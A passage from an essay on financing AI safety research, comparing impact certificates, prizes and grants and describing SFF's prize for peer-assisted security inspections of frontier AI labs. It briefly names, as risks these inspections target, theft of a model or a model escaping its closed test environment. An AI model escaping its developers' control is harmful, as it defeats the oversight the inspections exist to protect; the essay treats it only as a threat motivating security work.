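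Selling certificates to investors works only if the investors can tell good projects from bad ones. They face the same difficulty as a grantmaker, but they lose their own money when they are wrong. The researcher may also work less hard once she has been paid, which is a reason for her to keep part of the certificate.

Certificates can also reward gambles that are bad for society. Consider a project with an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $3 million of harm. On average, it does $1 million of net harm. But nobody can make the certificate's holder pay for the harm, so the certificate is worth up to $500,000 to an investor. A funder can discourage such projects by paying only a project's expected value when it began, including the harm it might have done, even if it turned out well.

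The trials so far have been small. In 2015 Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, and the researcher Katja Grace bought certificates for finished projects such as research posts. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and the team behind Manifund ran a $20,000 trial of an impact market for forecasting projects. These trials showed that people will create and trade certificates, but $20,000 is too little to attract professional investors, and the projects were not safety research. Harms would welcome partnerships between researchers and investors, but nobody seems to have published evidence that certificates have funded much safety work.

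Funders have paid for past work on a much larger scale without certificates. In January 2024 Optimism, a blockchain project, gave 501 projects a total of 30 million of its tokens, worth roughly $100 million at the time, for software and other work that had already helped its users. Voters chose from more than 600 applicants, far more than any one voter could study closely, but they could at least see which software people used. Funders of safety research often have no such evidence.

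### Inspections between rival companies

SFF's new prize is for "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" (ISPA) inspections, which look for dangers that arise before a company releases a model. For example, someone might steal the model, or it might get out of the closed environment where the company tests it.

Each inspection involves three organizations, according to 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*:

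- The independent supervisor is a non-government body with expertise in auditing AI. It starts the inspection, takes the main responsibility for it and acts for the public.
- The peer assistant is another frontier AI company, which the supervisor hires as a contractor. It provides extra experts, computing power and AI tools.
- The inspected company agrees to the inspection in order to improve its security and earn trust.

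If two companies inspect each other, all three roles must exist for each company's inspection of the other. Only non-government organizations can win the prize. It has no deadline or formal application, but an organization can ask SFF beforehand whether its plan would qualify.

Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a matching rate of 1:2 with other funders. If this means that Tallinn adds $1 for every $2 from others, the whole match requires $10 million from them and brings the total to $20 million, which is the published maximum. For M million dollars from other funders, up to 10, the prize in millions is

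5 + 1.5 · M.

A donor who gives $2 million therefore raises the prize by $3 million. Since 2025, SFF has also used matching pledges to attract outside donations to some of its ordinary grantees.

Even a $20 million prize is tiny for the companies, since it would pay only about 20 researchers at $1 million each for a year. It is a large sum for a nonprofit auditor, which could employ ten people for four years at a full cost of $500,000 each per year. If organizing an inspection costs $5 million, the auditor breaks even on a $20 million prize with a 25 percent chance of success, but on a $5 million prize only if success is certain.

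Much of the uncertainty is about whether two rivals will agree to take part. Each has some reason to, because a dangerous model that escapes from one company threatens the others too. But an inspector from a rival could learn trade secrets, and the companies with the worst security have the most to hide. Two companies that inspect each other may also both be lenient in the hope of being treated the same way. The independent supervisor is partly meant to prevent this, and it will be more credible if it doesn't depend on either company for future work.

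### Duplicated effort

The teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, which was won in 2004, spent more than $100 million in total. Harms argues that prizes sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants do. That is true if only the funder's dollars are counted, but society also bears the losing teams' costs.

Some of that effort is useful. When nobody knows which method will work, it makes sense to try several, as CEPI does with vaccines. Losing teams may also learn something or publish what they found. More effort is wasted when entrants repeat one another, and ARC grouped many of the proposals it received under a few common approaches. Open-ended prizes reduce the problem, because two researchers with different results can both win. SFF's advance vetting could also help if it leads organizations with similar plans to work together.

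### Judging a safety advance

ARC's counterexamples could show that a proposal failed, but not that it would work. Judges who rarely make mistakes can still reward mostly bad entries if good ones are rare. Suppose 5 percent of entries are real advances, and the judges accept 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 entries, they would accept 45 real advances and 95 others, so about two-thirds of the winners would not deserve their prizes. If winners also had to pass a second, independent panel with the same error rates, about four-fifths of them would be real advances.

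Independent judges are expensive, and small funds do without them. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* describes Harms as the fund's sole manager and a first-time grantmaker. Harms has taken some precautions, such as excluding family members and everyone currently at MIRI from awards. In the discussion of *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms mentions setting aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility, so it is possible to win without agreeing with the judge.

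Funders can also pick questions whose answers are easier to check. The think tank IFP recommends prizes for verification technology, which would help check whether AI developers keep their commitments. Judges could test such a device by trying to cheat it. Delaney mentions the opposite extreme, a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment," which a diverse panel of researchers would award only if they were highly confident that the problem had been solved. He doubts that one big prize is the best approach, since progress will probably come in many small steps.

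*Proposal for an AI Safety Prize* would also require an idea to be specific enough that someone reasonably skilled in the field could act on it. It would exclude advances used to improve a product's performance instead of its safety. That rule would be hard to apply to a method that makes a model both more reliable and more useful.

### Results that nobody sees

Prizes favor work that has already produced visible results. Harms is unlikely to fund theory that would seem too esoteric to "someone like Joe Carlsmith," a philosopher who writes about AI risk, because the fund aims to influence the systems that companies actually build. This keeps the research relevant, but it may exclude work whose use becomes clear only after ten years. Letting the same work win again later partly addresses this problem.

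An inspection that finds no faults is harder to reward. The company may have excellent security, or the inspectors may not have looked hard. If the judges pay only for faults, inspectors will avoid well-run companies and exaggerate small problems. Paying for a thorough search would be better. The supervisor could, for example, have someone hide ten known faults in a test system and count how many the inspectors find. Inspectors who find nine of the ten have probably searched well, even if they find nothing else. They could still miss a new kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

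### Researchers without savings

Combining a grant with a prize greatly reduces this problem. If the researcher who gives up $200,000 gets a grant of $150,000, she has $50,000 left to recover, so with a 5 percent chance of winning, she needs a prize of $1 million to break even. The grant makes a much larger difference if she dislikes risk. If she also has savings of $300,000, the grant lowers the prize she needs from $8.2 billion to about $3.3 million.

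The Corrigibility Research Fund follows this pattern. Harms wants to use grants to start projects and prizes to support them once they have proved their quality. SFF will also consider grants for organizations that plan ISPA inspections.

Grants are competitive too. The fund's first applicants asked for about $2.5 million in total and received $132,000, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. Harms thought many of the rejected applicants deserved money. But a grant application should take no more than a few hours, while someone who does a large project for a prize and doesn't win may lose a year's income.
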